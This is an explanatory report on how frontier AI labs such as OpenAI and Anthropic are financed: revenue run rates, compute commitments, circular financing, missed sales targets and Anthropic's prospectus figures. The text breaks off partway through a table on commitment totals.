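# Can frontier AI labs meet the revenue and AGI targets behind their fundraising, and what happens if they miss?

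## How frontier AI labs are financed and what they promise investors

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are stand-alone companies that depend on selling access to their models. Google, Meta and SpaceX run labs inside larger businesses. All of them pay for computing power well before they know how many customers will want it. The stand-alone labs use investors' money to cover the costs that their revenue doesn't. To raise that money, they forecast how much they will sell, which products will grow fastest and, in some cases, when they will reach artificial general intelligence.

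Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, but the field has no agreed test for it. One company may mean a system that can do most paid jobs, another may mean a system that makes scientific discoveries, and a contract may use its own definition.

### Why the money has to come first

A lab pays to develop a model before the model earns anything, and then pays for the computing power used in every answer. With ordinary software, serving one more user costs almost nothing. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. *Can AI companies become profitable*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a gross margin of about 30%, compared with the 60 to 80% typical of software companies. It also estimates that after salaries and marketing, OpenAI roughly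 broke even on running the model, before counting research costs. A successor replaced GPT-5 after about four months, probably too soon for it to have earned back what OpenAI spent on research in the four months before launch.

Better margins alone would not close the gap, because labs keep getting bigger. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the arithmetic, simplified here to round numbers. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power at $1 each. It uses 50 to serve customers, who pay $100, so sales also cover the 50 units used for research. Now suppose the lab will need 300 units next year, 150 of them for customers, and wants to use that same 150 for research this year. Research alone would then take more than the 100 units the lab has, so someone else has to pay for the extra computing.

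On this view, growth causes the losses, and they should shrink when it slows, provided customers stay and rivals do not force prices down. Growth had not slowed much by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing was rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, that building and reserving a data center takes one to two years. A lab must therefore order computing today based on the revenue it expects by then. Amodei started from revenue of about $10 billion a year, growing tenfold annually, which would reach $1 trillion in two years. Fivefold growth would bring it to $250 billion. Amodei said that a company that had bought $1 trillion of computing would go bankrupt even if its revenue came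 in at $800 billion. A lab that orders too little has to turn customers away.

Labs raise money by selling shares to investment funds and technology companies, and eventually to the public. They also rent much of their computing capacity, so the companies they rent from do much of the borrowing. These are the big cloud companies and the "neoclouds", smaller firms that rent out AI chips they have often bought on credit. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes how the large technology companies used to pay for investment out of their own cash flow but are now turning to debt. Morgan Stanley estimates cited in the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* suggest that debt could supply more than half of the outside finance that data centers need from 2026 to 2028. Repaying some of that debt depends on the tenant's lease payments, so when the tenant is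 a lab, the loan can depend on the lab meeting its sales forecast, even though the lab didn't borrow the money.

### Three kinds of target

The broadest promise is total revenue by a given year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts Anthropic's annualized sales of $65 billion at a third of the company's projection for 2028, which implies a projection of nearly $200 billion. Investors are also given break-even dates. Fortune, citing news accounts, reports that forecasts given to investors had Anthropic breaking even in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030.

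A lab may also promise revenue from a specific product line, such as coding tools, advertising or agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). These promises deserve more attention than they get, because the total revenue forecast often depends on them. For example, a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue might forecast $30 billion in three years. If its established product can plausibly reach $15 billion, the other $15 billion has to come from products that hardly sell yet. The lab could also meet its total forecast despite the new line failing, if the established product sells better than expected. Investors who paid for the new line would then own a different business from the one they thought they were buying.

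A dated capability goal is a target for what models will be able to do by a certain time. The best-known example is AGI by a given year. Another is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads it as the core of the business plan the company has put to investors, along with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails.

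Accountants can check a lab's revenue but not whether it has reached AGI, and a lab that picks its own definition of AGI has some say over when it has met the target. The goal still affects spending and sales forecasts. A lab that expects far more capable models in two years orders computing power for them now, and a forecast of several-fold sales growth may make sense only if those models appear. Some contracts have also tied rights or payments to AGI, in terms called AGI clauses.

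### How to read a revenue figure

Most of the revenue figures in the news are annualized revenue, or run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. For example, a hypothetical lab might sell $100 million of services every month, plus an extra $80 million in March to one customer for a single project. By multiplying March's sales by twelve, the lab could truthfully announce annualized revenue of $2.16 billion. Scaling up the full first quarter would give $1.52 billion. Its actual revenue for the year would be $1.28 billion.

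Run rate suits subscriptions, where next month's sales look much like this month's, but labs charge for much of their service by usage. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* warns that a seasonally strong quarter can inflate the growth implied by a run rate. Morningstar divides the $65 billion figure by twelve to get about $5.4 billion a month, which is closer to what the company observed.

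A run rate can also exceed booked revenue because sales are rising. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That is a pace of $40 billion a year. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the company's annualized revenue at $50 billion in early October. The two figures are compatible because the quarterly total includes earlier weeks, when sales were lower.

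When a customer buys a lab's model through a cloud company, the cloud company keeps a cut. Gross revenue counts everything the customer paid, while net revenue counts only the lab's share. If the customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the lab's gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $80. If the computing behind the answers costs the lab $40, it has $40 left under either measure.

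| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's cut, as an expense | $20 | none |
| Cost of serving the customer | $40 | $40 |
| Left over | $40 | $40 |
| Left over, as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |

Both columns show the same sale, but the lab that reports gross looks a quarter larger, while the lab that reports net looks more profitable per dollar of revenue. Accounting rules allow either treatment, depending on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service. Mills reports that Anthropic counts such sales gross and OpenAI counts certain partner sales net, which is why OpenAI's annualized revenue appeared in the press as both $70 billion and $50 billion.

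A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a prospectus, on a form called the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and is legally liable for material misstatements in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, carries the standard warnings that the information is incomplete and may change, and that the regulator has not ruled on its accuracy. But its figures still deserve more weight than those a reporter gets from someone briefed on an investor presentation. The filing also sets out Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

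### Cash, commitments and instalments

Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it receives in a period. It differs from an accounting loss. When a customer pays for a year in advance, the whole payment reduces that month's burn, but the company records the revenue month by month. When a lab pays staff partly in shares, the shares count as an expense but use no cash. Fortune cites forecasts that Anthropic would spend $2.8 billion more cash than it took in during 2025. Epoch AI, drawing on other press reports, gives a projected loss of $5.2 billion for the same year, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. The forecasts may date from different months, but anyone who treats loss and burn as the same thing will badly misjudge how long a lab's money lasts.

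A compute commitment is a contract to buy or rent a stated amount of computing capacity over several years. In many such contracts, the lab owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft work this way, though Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Because payments are spread over years, the headline total is a poor guide to next year's bill. Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments, $70.7 billion, or about 8%, is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

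Investors may pay in instalments, called tranches, so the amount announced can be several times what the lab has received. They often pay a tranche only if the lab meets a condition, such as a sales figure or a public listing. In April 2026 Amazon committed another $25 billion to Anthropic but paid only $5 billion upfront, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

A down round is a fundraising round that values a company at less than the previous round did. Suppose a lab last raised money at a $100 billion valuation and now needs $6 billion. At the old valuation, new investors would get 6% of the company. At $60 billion, they would get 10%, leaving existing owners with a smaller share. Staff who are paid partly in shares lose some of the value of that pay. Earlier investors may also have contracts that give them extra shares to make up for the lower valuation, which further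 reduces everyone else's stake. A lab that must raise money every year cannot easily wait for a higher valuation.

### Circular financing

Some of the labs' investors are also their suppliers. In circular financing, a chip or cloud company invests in or lends to a lab, which then buys that company's chips or computing services. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends all the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker gets its cash back, less the cost of making the chips, and its accounts show $10 billion of new sales and a stake in the lab.

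Supplier financing can be ordinary business. Fortune (2025), writing about the chipmaker Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, pointed out that suppliers in many industries finance their customers to some degree. The Financial Times' *Nvidia’s chips may be novel, but its ‘circular financing’ isn’t* compares the practice to financing by planemakers and telecoms equipment manufacturers. A planemaker that helps an airline buy aircraft is betting that passengers will buy tickets. Supplier credit suits a buyer that has real customers but needs the equipment before it can serve them, and a growing lab is roughly in that position.

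In Asia Times, the economist Noah Smith contrasts supplier credit with round-tripping, in which companies buy from each other to inflate their reported revenue. A useful way to tell them apart is to check whether customers outside the loop end up paying to use the goods. If paying users keep the chips busy, the chipmaker has extended credit to a sound customer. Nobody can check this on the day of the deal, because the chips are installed first and any paying users arrive a year or two later.

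In the meantime, the sale counts as demand. If a chipmaker's revenue rises from $40 billion to $50 billion and its own investments paid for the extra $10 billion, an analyst who projects another 25% growth is assuming that the chipmaker will keep investing. The Bank of England warned in July 2026 that AI companies' revenue forecasts may reflect arrangements of this sort. If the lab falters, the supplier also loses both a customer and the value of its stake. A guarantee creates a similar exposure without requiring cash at the start. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in a morning in July when reports emerged that it might backstop the financing of a data center for OpenAI, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026).

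How worrying these deals are depends partly on their size. In October 2025, UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* judged them significant but not overwhelming and rejected the comparison with past technology bubbles. Announced sums can also overstate what companies have committed. Nvidia cautioned investors in November 2025 that its $100 billion plan might never become a definitive agreement, according to Global Finance's *AI’s Financial Circle Game*. But UBS was writing before the commitments of 2026. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and finds it increasingly likely that trouble in one area will spread to another.

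### Three kinds of miss

News reports use "missed its target" for events with very different consequences. The mildest is falling short of an internal plan. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI's quarterly performance nearly 20% below internal projections. Managers often set such plans higher than they expect to achieve, to push their staff, and outsiders have no claim against the company when it falls short. The company may hire fewer people or delay a project.

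Missing a forecast given to investors has more serious consequences than missing an internal goal. Investors may offer a lower price in the next round or withhold a tranche whose condition the lab has not met. They can also sue if they believe the company knew the forecast was unrealistic when it gave it to them, though an honest forecast that turns out wrong is not fraud. Press reports often don't make clear whether a leaked projection was a management goal or a figure that investors relied on.

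A lab that fails to make the payments it owes under a contract is in default. The supplier can then withhold capacity, sue or agree to easier terms. A supplier that has built a data center around one tenant may well agree to easier terms to avoid leaving the building empty.

None of these events necessarily leads to the next. A lab with large reserves can miss its forecasts for years and still pay its bills. But if a lab has committed nearly all its expected revenue, a shortfall can bankrupt it, as in Amodei's hypothetical example of a company that reached 80% of its forecast. Missing an AGI date doesn't by itself put a lab in default, but the lab must still pay for the computing power it ordered for that date on the contract's schedule.

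## OpenAI's revenue target for 2026 and the stall in its sales

OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and lost about $21 billion, according to TechSpot. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives a loss of about $38.5 billion, from audited accounts that the Financial Times also checked. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI spent $34 billion, $21 billion more than its revenue, and most of the remaining loss came from accounting charges that used no cash.

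OpenAI forecast revenue of $36 billion for 2026, rising to $350 billion in 2030, in a presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal. The Financial Times obtained the presentation, and Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* relays the main figures. Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times story (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*).

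In early December OpenAI still looked likely to come close to $36 billion in revenue for the year. But it was missing its target for annualized revenue at year-end, which matters more for 2027 than for 2026.

### Missed goals in the spring, then a strong summer

The Wall Street Journal reported in late April that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among business customers (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports*, 2026). OpenAI also missed its first-quarter revenue goal, according to The Decoder. ChatGPT had failed to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It had 900 million by February, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and The Next Web put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $25 billion.

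These were only internal goals, but missing them worried Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer. She told other leaders that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough, according to Capital Brief's summary of the Journal's report. Directors questioned why Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted more computing power during a slowdown.

Tech analyst Gene Munster accepted the story as true but called the reaction "over-analyzing" (Roytburg, 2026, *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*). Sales over the next five months supported his view. Third-quarter revenue was nearly 50% higher than second-quarter revenue and nearly three times that of a year earlier, according to Bloomberg figures in 杨 (2026, *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*). Annualized revenue roughly doubled between April and the end of September, if the reports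 from both dates count partner sales the same way.

OpenAI's adjusted losses shrank relative to sales in the third quarter but grew in dollars. 杨 reports that its adjusted operating margin, which is its operating result as a share of revenue, excluding some costs, improved from -150% in the second quarter to -109% in the third. Revenue rose 50% to $10 billion, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion. The adjusted loss therefore rose from about $10 billion to $10.9 billion. Including the excluded costs, the third-quarter operating loss was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

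### Why $68 billion became $50 billion

In early October OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue had been about $50 billion at the end of September. News outlets had widely reported $68 billion. The company said it expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. Rao (2026) notes in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* that outsiders watch these figures for signs of demand for the most advanced models generally.

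The gap is mostly the partners' share of sales made through them, which the $68 billion figure includes and the $50 billion figure excludes. If that share explains the whole gap, partners keep about $18 billion a year, or 26% of the $68 billion. Many customers pay OpenAI directly, so partners would have to keep more than 26% of the sales they handle.

Landymore (2026) calls the revision a "plummet" in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. That's misleading if it suggests that customers had stopped paying, because reporting net revenue instead of gross doesn't change how much money OpenAI keeps. But investors had a reason to be annoyed. OpenAI was then asking for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which is 21 times annualized revenue of $68 billion and 28 times annualized revenue of $50 billion.

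If OpenAI's $70 billion year-end target used the same net basis as its $50 billion figure, the company was forecasting a 40% rise in three months. Comparing the target with the $68 billion figure would then wrongly suggest almost no growth.

### Two flat months

On December 3 the Journal reported that the rise had not begun and that annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the internal outlook. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) notes that the Journal's sources were anonymous and that OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates annualized revenue.

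A 20% shortfall implies an internal outlook of about $62 billion. That outlook and the $70 billion forecast that investors heard about may well be the same plan for two different dates. Sales would have to grow by about 12% a month to get from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December. At that rate, they would reach $62.6 billion at the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% less than that.

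In that case OpenAI is behind on both a private goal and a forecast it gave investors, and it would need to raise sales by 40% in December to catch up. But the shortfall may instead be relative to the internal outlook for the quarter, which is how *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) describes it. If managers expected only $62 billion by the end of December, OpenAI gave investors a more optimistic number than it used itself, which would be harder to explain to them than a weak quarter.

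Flat sales in the fourth quarter would have little effect on OpenAI's 2026 revenue. Annualized revenue of about $25 billion suggests roughly $6 billion for the first quarter. With $6.7 billion for the second quarter, $10 billion for the third and $12.5 billion for the fourth if sales stay flat, the year comes to about $35 billion. Steady growth to an annualized $70 billion would have added only about $2.4 billion to the fourth quarter, but OpenAI would have started 2027 with sales 40% higher.

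The Journal's sources blamed much of the stall on GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. 박 reports that after the strong third quarter, neither individuals nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped. Forlini reports that several early testers publicly said they disliked the model. One "genuinely hated" parts of it and would not recommend it for coding over Anthropic's Opus 5.5, though its ability to operate a computer impressed him. Google's Neon model, released around the same time, got a better reception and was taking market share.

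GPT-6.2 can't fully explain the stall, because it only came out in November and sales had been flat since the end of September. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and had no major new model to offer in October, so customers may have had no new reason to spend more that month. If so, November is more worrying, since OpenAI then had a new model to sell and sales still didn't rise. But one month is very little evidence, and large businesses can take longer than that to move their work to a new model.

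### How much computing OpenAI has promised to buy

Press reports have given at least four totals for OpenAI's computing plans since late 2025. Altman had laid out the largest, $1.4 trillion over eight years, by November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. The July presentation put spending at about $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In December the Journal reported about $750 billion of commitments by the end of the decade.

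| Date of figure | Amount | Period | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Through 2033 | Altman's overall plan |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Through 2030 | Target for compute |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Forecast spending on computing power and infrastructure |
| December 2026 | About $750 billion | To the end of the decade | Compute commitments |

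The February figure of $600 billion is about a quarter less than the $792 billion that HSBC estimated OpenAI's cloud and infrastructure would cost from late 2025 to 2030. It is also less than half the total in OpenAI's earlier plan, but that plan ran for three more years. The July figure is 43% higher than February's, though Stan cautions that it may include infrastructure that February's left out.

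If sales disappoint, it matters more how much of OpenAI's planned spending is under contract, because OpenAI can cancel purchases it has only forecast. If the July and December totals cover similar things, most of the planned spending is already under contract.

OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn fell even as its computing bill rose. In May it expected to burn about $305 billion from 2026 to 2030, and in July about $278 billion. Stan explains that partners are financing much of the construction. OpenAI pays them gradually through rent, and the burn forecast leaves out any rent due after 2030. The company also expects far more revenue. Its forecast for 2030 rose from about $200 billion in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), to $350 billion by July.

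### How fast sales would have to grow

A simplified calculation gives a sense of the growth that $750 billion of commitments would require. Suppose that OpenAI must pay the full amount between 2027 and 2030, that sales in 2026 are $50 billion, and that sales alone have to cover the bill. If sales are multiplied by *g* each year, total sales over the four years are

$$50\,(g + g^2 + g^3 + g^4) \text{ billion dollars.}$$

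OpenAI also has to pay for staff, marketing and other expenses. If compute takes half of revenue, the company needs $1.5 trillion of sales over the four years, so the bracket must equal 30. That gives *g* = 2, meaning sales must double every year. If compute takes all the revenue and investors pay for everything else, the bracket must equal 15 and sales must grow by about 60% a year.

| | Growth needed | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
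| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute takes half of revenue | 100% a year | $100bn | $200bn | $400bn | $800bn |
| Compute takes all revenue | About 60% a year | $80bn | $129bn | $207bn | $333bn |
| Compute takes all revenue and sales are flat in 2027 | 100% a year from 2028 | $50bn | $100bn | $200bn | $400bn |

OpenAI's plan is close to the second row. The July presentation forecasts $856 billion of computing costs from 2026 to 2030, slightly more than the $840 billion of revenue it forecasts for the same period. The half-of-revenue case requires $800 billion of sales in 2030, more than twice the company's forecast. OpenAI therefore plans to keep raising money this decade to help pay for computing while sales catch up.

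Growth of 60% a year would be a sharp slowdown for OpenAI, whose revenue is nearly tripling in 2026, but it is far more than the zero growth of October and November. If sales stayed flat for a year, they would then have to double in each of the next three years, even if OpenAI spent every dollar of revenue on compute (last row of the table).

The example understates the growth OpenAI needs because it treats $50 billion as sales for 2026, when the company expects to book about $36 billion. Starting from the lower figure raises the required growth to about 79% a year if compute takes all revenue and about 121% if it takes half. But the example may overstate the required growth in other ways. Some of the $750 billion may fall in 2026, and suppliers may agree to later payment. OpenAI could also rent out capacity it doesn't need, if there is demand for it then.

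### How long the cash lasts

OpenAI had more than $130 billion of cash at the end of September. Much of it presumably came from a March funding round in which investors agreed to put in $122 billion, some of it subject to conditions, at a valuation of $852 billion. In early December The Information reported that the company expected to burn $45 billion in 2026. An earlier forecast was $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027, according to The Decoder.

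If the July total of $278 billion still holds, subtracting $45 billion for 2026 leaves $233 billion for 2027 through 2030, or about $58 billion a year. OpenAI might start 2027 with around $120 billion after paying for the fourth quarter, which would last about two years. It would then have to find more than $100 billion to get through 2030. The Financial Times similarly reported that the company would use up its March funding by 2028.

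A bad quarter won't stop OpenAI from paying its suppliers next year. But the July forecast depends on revenue rising nearly tenfold by 2030, and if sales fall behind that path, the company will burn more cash than forecast unless it can cut costs. In November 2025, HSBC expected OpenAI's revenue to exceed $213 billion in 2030, more than the company itself was forecasting then, and still found a funding gap of $207 billion.

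### OpenAI's reply and the sceptics' case

OpenAI said in response to the Journal's story that the technology was very early in realizing its economic potential. It told Forlini that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, and pointed to rapid growth in advertising and new opportunities in cybersecurity. According to 박, the company also says its cash lets it plan for the long term, and it is preparing a new group of models for markets such as cybersecurity.

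OpenAI's record in 2026 supports this argument. It was missing monthly targets early in the year and then had a quarter in which revenue grew by nearly half. A spring forecast that assumed the slowdown would continue would have been far too low by September. Sales that depend on model releases are likely to come in bursts, and a company with two years of cash can wait for the next one. But the published reply does not dispute that annualized revenue stayed at $50 billion. The doubling in business sales also happened before the stall.

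Sceptics mainly argue that demand for AI is growing but customers are moving to OpenAI's competitors. City AM's *The AI bubble has a name* made this case after the April reports, noting that ChatGPT's share of web traffic to generative AI services had fallen from 86.7% to 64.5% in a year, while the share of Google's Gemini had risen from 5.7% to 21.5%. Landymore makes a similar argument about business customers, among whom Anthropic leads. Losing market share would be a more serious problem for OpenAI than a disappointing model. It can release a better model in a few months, but it ordered its computing capacity on the assumption that it would keep a large share of the market.

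Web traffic is a weak guide to revenue, since it misses companies that build OpenAI's models into their own software. OpenAI's sales also rose for most of the year even as its share of a fast-growing market fell. Sales then stopped rising in October and November, which fits the sceptics' account better than anything in the spring figures did, but the stall may also reflect a gap between releases of good models. The product was probably the cause if OpenAI's next well-reviewed release brings customers back, but the sceptics will have a much stronger case if customers praise the model and still don't spend more.

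### The smaller funding round and the delayed listing

Investors had begun to offer less before the December report. In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by late October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) cites sources who called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing. A week later the company reduced the amount to about $20 billion as AI shares fell and some investors cut their commitments, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026).

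Even the smaller amount has been hard to raise. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by the start of December and had given investors more time to commit. A financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their firm's wealthy clients wanted to take part. According to Landymore, investors complained that they couldn't see enough of OpenAI's finances and that it was spending cash too quickly.

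OpenAI can do without the missing $9 billion for now, since it would cover less than three months of cash burn at the 2026 rate. The $1.25 trillion valuation is also 47% higher than the one in March. But OpenAI needs to raise more than ten times the missing amount by 2030, and it is already struggling to find investors at the current price. Investors from the United Arab Emirates are likely to be the largest backers. Their deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region, so some of their money could return to the Emirates as rent.

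A public listing would give OpenAI access to much more money. The company filed confidentially for one in June, but Altman said in September that it would not list in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. It now plans to list in 2027, in the first half of the year according to the Financial Times. There were also commercial reasons to delay. Altman and Friar had already disagreed over the timing in April, and PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026), an analyst note from the second quarter, called a listing in the fourth quarter of 2026 unrealistic after the missed revenue targets.

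PitchBook also warned that investors would value the other frontier labs against the first one to list. Anthropic listed in November. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "the biggest loser" from that listing, partly because the two compete for the same investors' money. But Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their offer price on December 4, which Forlini thinks could help OpenAI if it restores growth in time. To list in the first half of 2027, OpenAI would have to publish a prospectus within months, and the most recent results in the prospectus would include the flat fourth quarter.

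## Anthropic's prospectus and what its accounts show

Anthropic has published a prospectus, which OpenAI has yet to do. The original filing, on October 26, 2026, included accounts for the first half of the year. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, added the third quarter. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

According to these accounts, Anthropic roughly breaks even on its operations. It probably has enough cash to pay its bills through 2030 even if sales stopped growing. A fall in sales would be much harder to survive, because most of its computing contracts are fixed and most of its customers are free to leave.

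### Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the results from the amendment. The first-quarter column below is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | More than 100% | 144% | 47% |
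| Operating result | -$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | -$0.6bn |
| Net result | -$14.4bn | -$66.3bn | -$23.3bn |

Anthropic was very small until recently. The research firm Sacra reports that large customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74%, of its revenue in the year to September 2026, which puts total revenue at about $35.3 billion. Subtracting the three quarters above leaves about $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025, and revenue for all of 2025 comes to roughly $4.6 billion. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that revenue grew 12-fold that year, so 2024 revenue was only about $0.4 billion.

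A growth rate usually falls as a company gets bigger, so the drop from 144% to 47% isn't alarming by itself. But Anthropic's growth also slowed in dollars, with quarterly sales rising by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Mowshowitz says the slowdown came from a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals', as customers disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) also points to cheaper models, many of them Chinese. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Even if it stayed at 47% a quarter, Anthropic's sales would more than quadruple in a year.

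Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion a year. Annualized revenue of $81 billion requires sales of $6.75 billion a month, 19% above the third-quarter average. Anthropic would reach that level around October if it kept growing at its third-quarter pace. Investors projecting further ahead have reason to assume slower growth, because Anthropic says in the prospectus, as quoted by Kahn, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time."

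So far Anthropic has done better than it told investors it would. In May the Wall Street Journal reported a company forecast of $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit for the second quarter. The actual results were $11.6 billion and $974 million, according to *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss* (Rijo, 2026). The forecast left out the cost of paying staff in shares. In the summer of 2025 the company had told investors not to expect a full year of profit until at least 2028.

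### How an operating profit became an $80 billion loss

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was about $0.7 billion. The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including training models. On that measure, Anthropic lost $1.7 billion in the first quarter and made $1.0 billion in the second.

The net result also includes gains and losses on the company's financing. Anthropic had raised some money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. It records these notes as debt at their current value, which rises with the share price.

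Suppose an investor lends a company $10 billion through notes that convert into 10% of its shares, when the company is worth $100 billion. If the company's value then rises to $300 billion, the notes are worth $30 billion. The company has to raise the debt in its accounts from $10 billion to $30 billion and record the $20 billion increase as a loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone anything. When the investor converts the notes, the debt disappears and the investor owns 10% of the company.

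Existing shareholders do bear a cost, because they gave up $30 billion of shares for $10 billion of cash. But they would have given up the same amount if the investor had bought the shares at the start.

Anthropic's largest such charge came in the second quarter. In May the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026), and the notes rose in value with it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) attributes $72 billion of the half-year loss to the revaluation. Operations account for $0.7 billion, which leaves about $8 billion for other items. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already, so losses of this kind should end.

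According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion since it was founded and still has $131 billion, so it has spent only about $10 billion more than it has earned. Most of its $42 billion loss in 2025, which Tangermann cites as a sign that Anthropic is "nowhere near profitable", therefore can't have been cash. Mowshowitz also reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026.

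The third-quarter operating loss is more informative than any of the net losses. Anthropic gave two main reasons for it. One was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches donations. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other was $5.0 billion of computing power rented on short-term contracts, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year ones. Anthropic needed the short-term contracts because it had ordered too little capacity in advance to keep up with demand.

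### What computing costs as a share of sales

The cost of answering customers' requests has grown far more slowly than sales. Kahn puts it at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier, while revenue rose 1,300%. That cost therefore fell from nearly 90% of revenue to about 15%. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, gives a margin of 80%, which excludes the cost of training models. That margin is at the top of the usual range for software companies.

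Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing, including training and research, in the second quarter, or 48% of revenue, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Radar Digital reports nearly $9 billion for the half-year, or about 55% of revenue. If both totals count the same costs, computing's share of revenue fell from around 70% in the first quarter to 48% in the second.

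Anthropic's computing costs may not stay as low as 48% of revenue. The company owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, an average of $17.7 billion a quarter, which is more than its entire revenue in the third quarter. To keep computing at 48% of revenue, it would need sales of about $147 billion over those twelve months and would have to grow by about a third every quarter. The comparison is rough because a company can spread the cost of some equipment over several years in its accounts.

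### Why the commitments total kept changing

News reports in October and November gave totals for Anthropic's spending commitments that ranged from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. Much of the difference comes from what each report counted, though Anthropic also signed new contracts in those weeks. Rijo notes that the October filing left the combined total blank, so readers had to add up the parts.

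| Total | Date | What it covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
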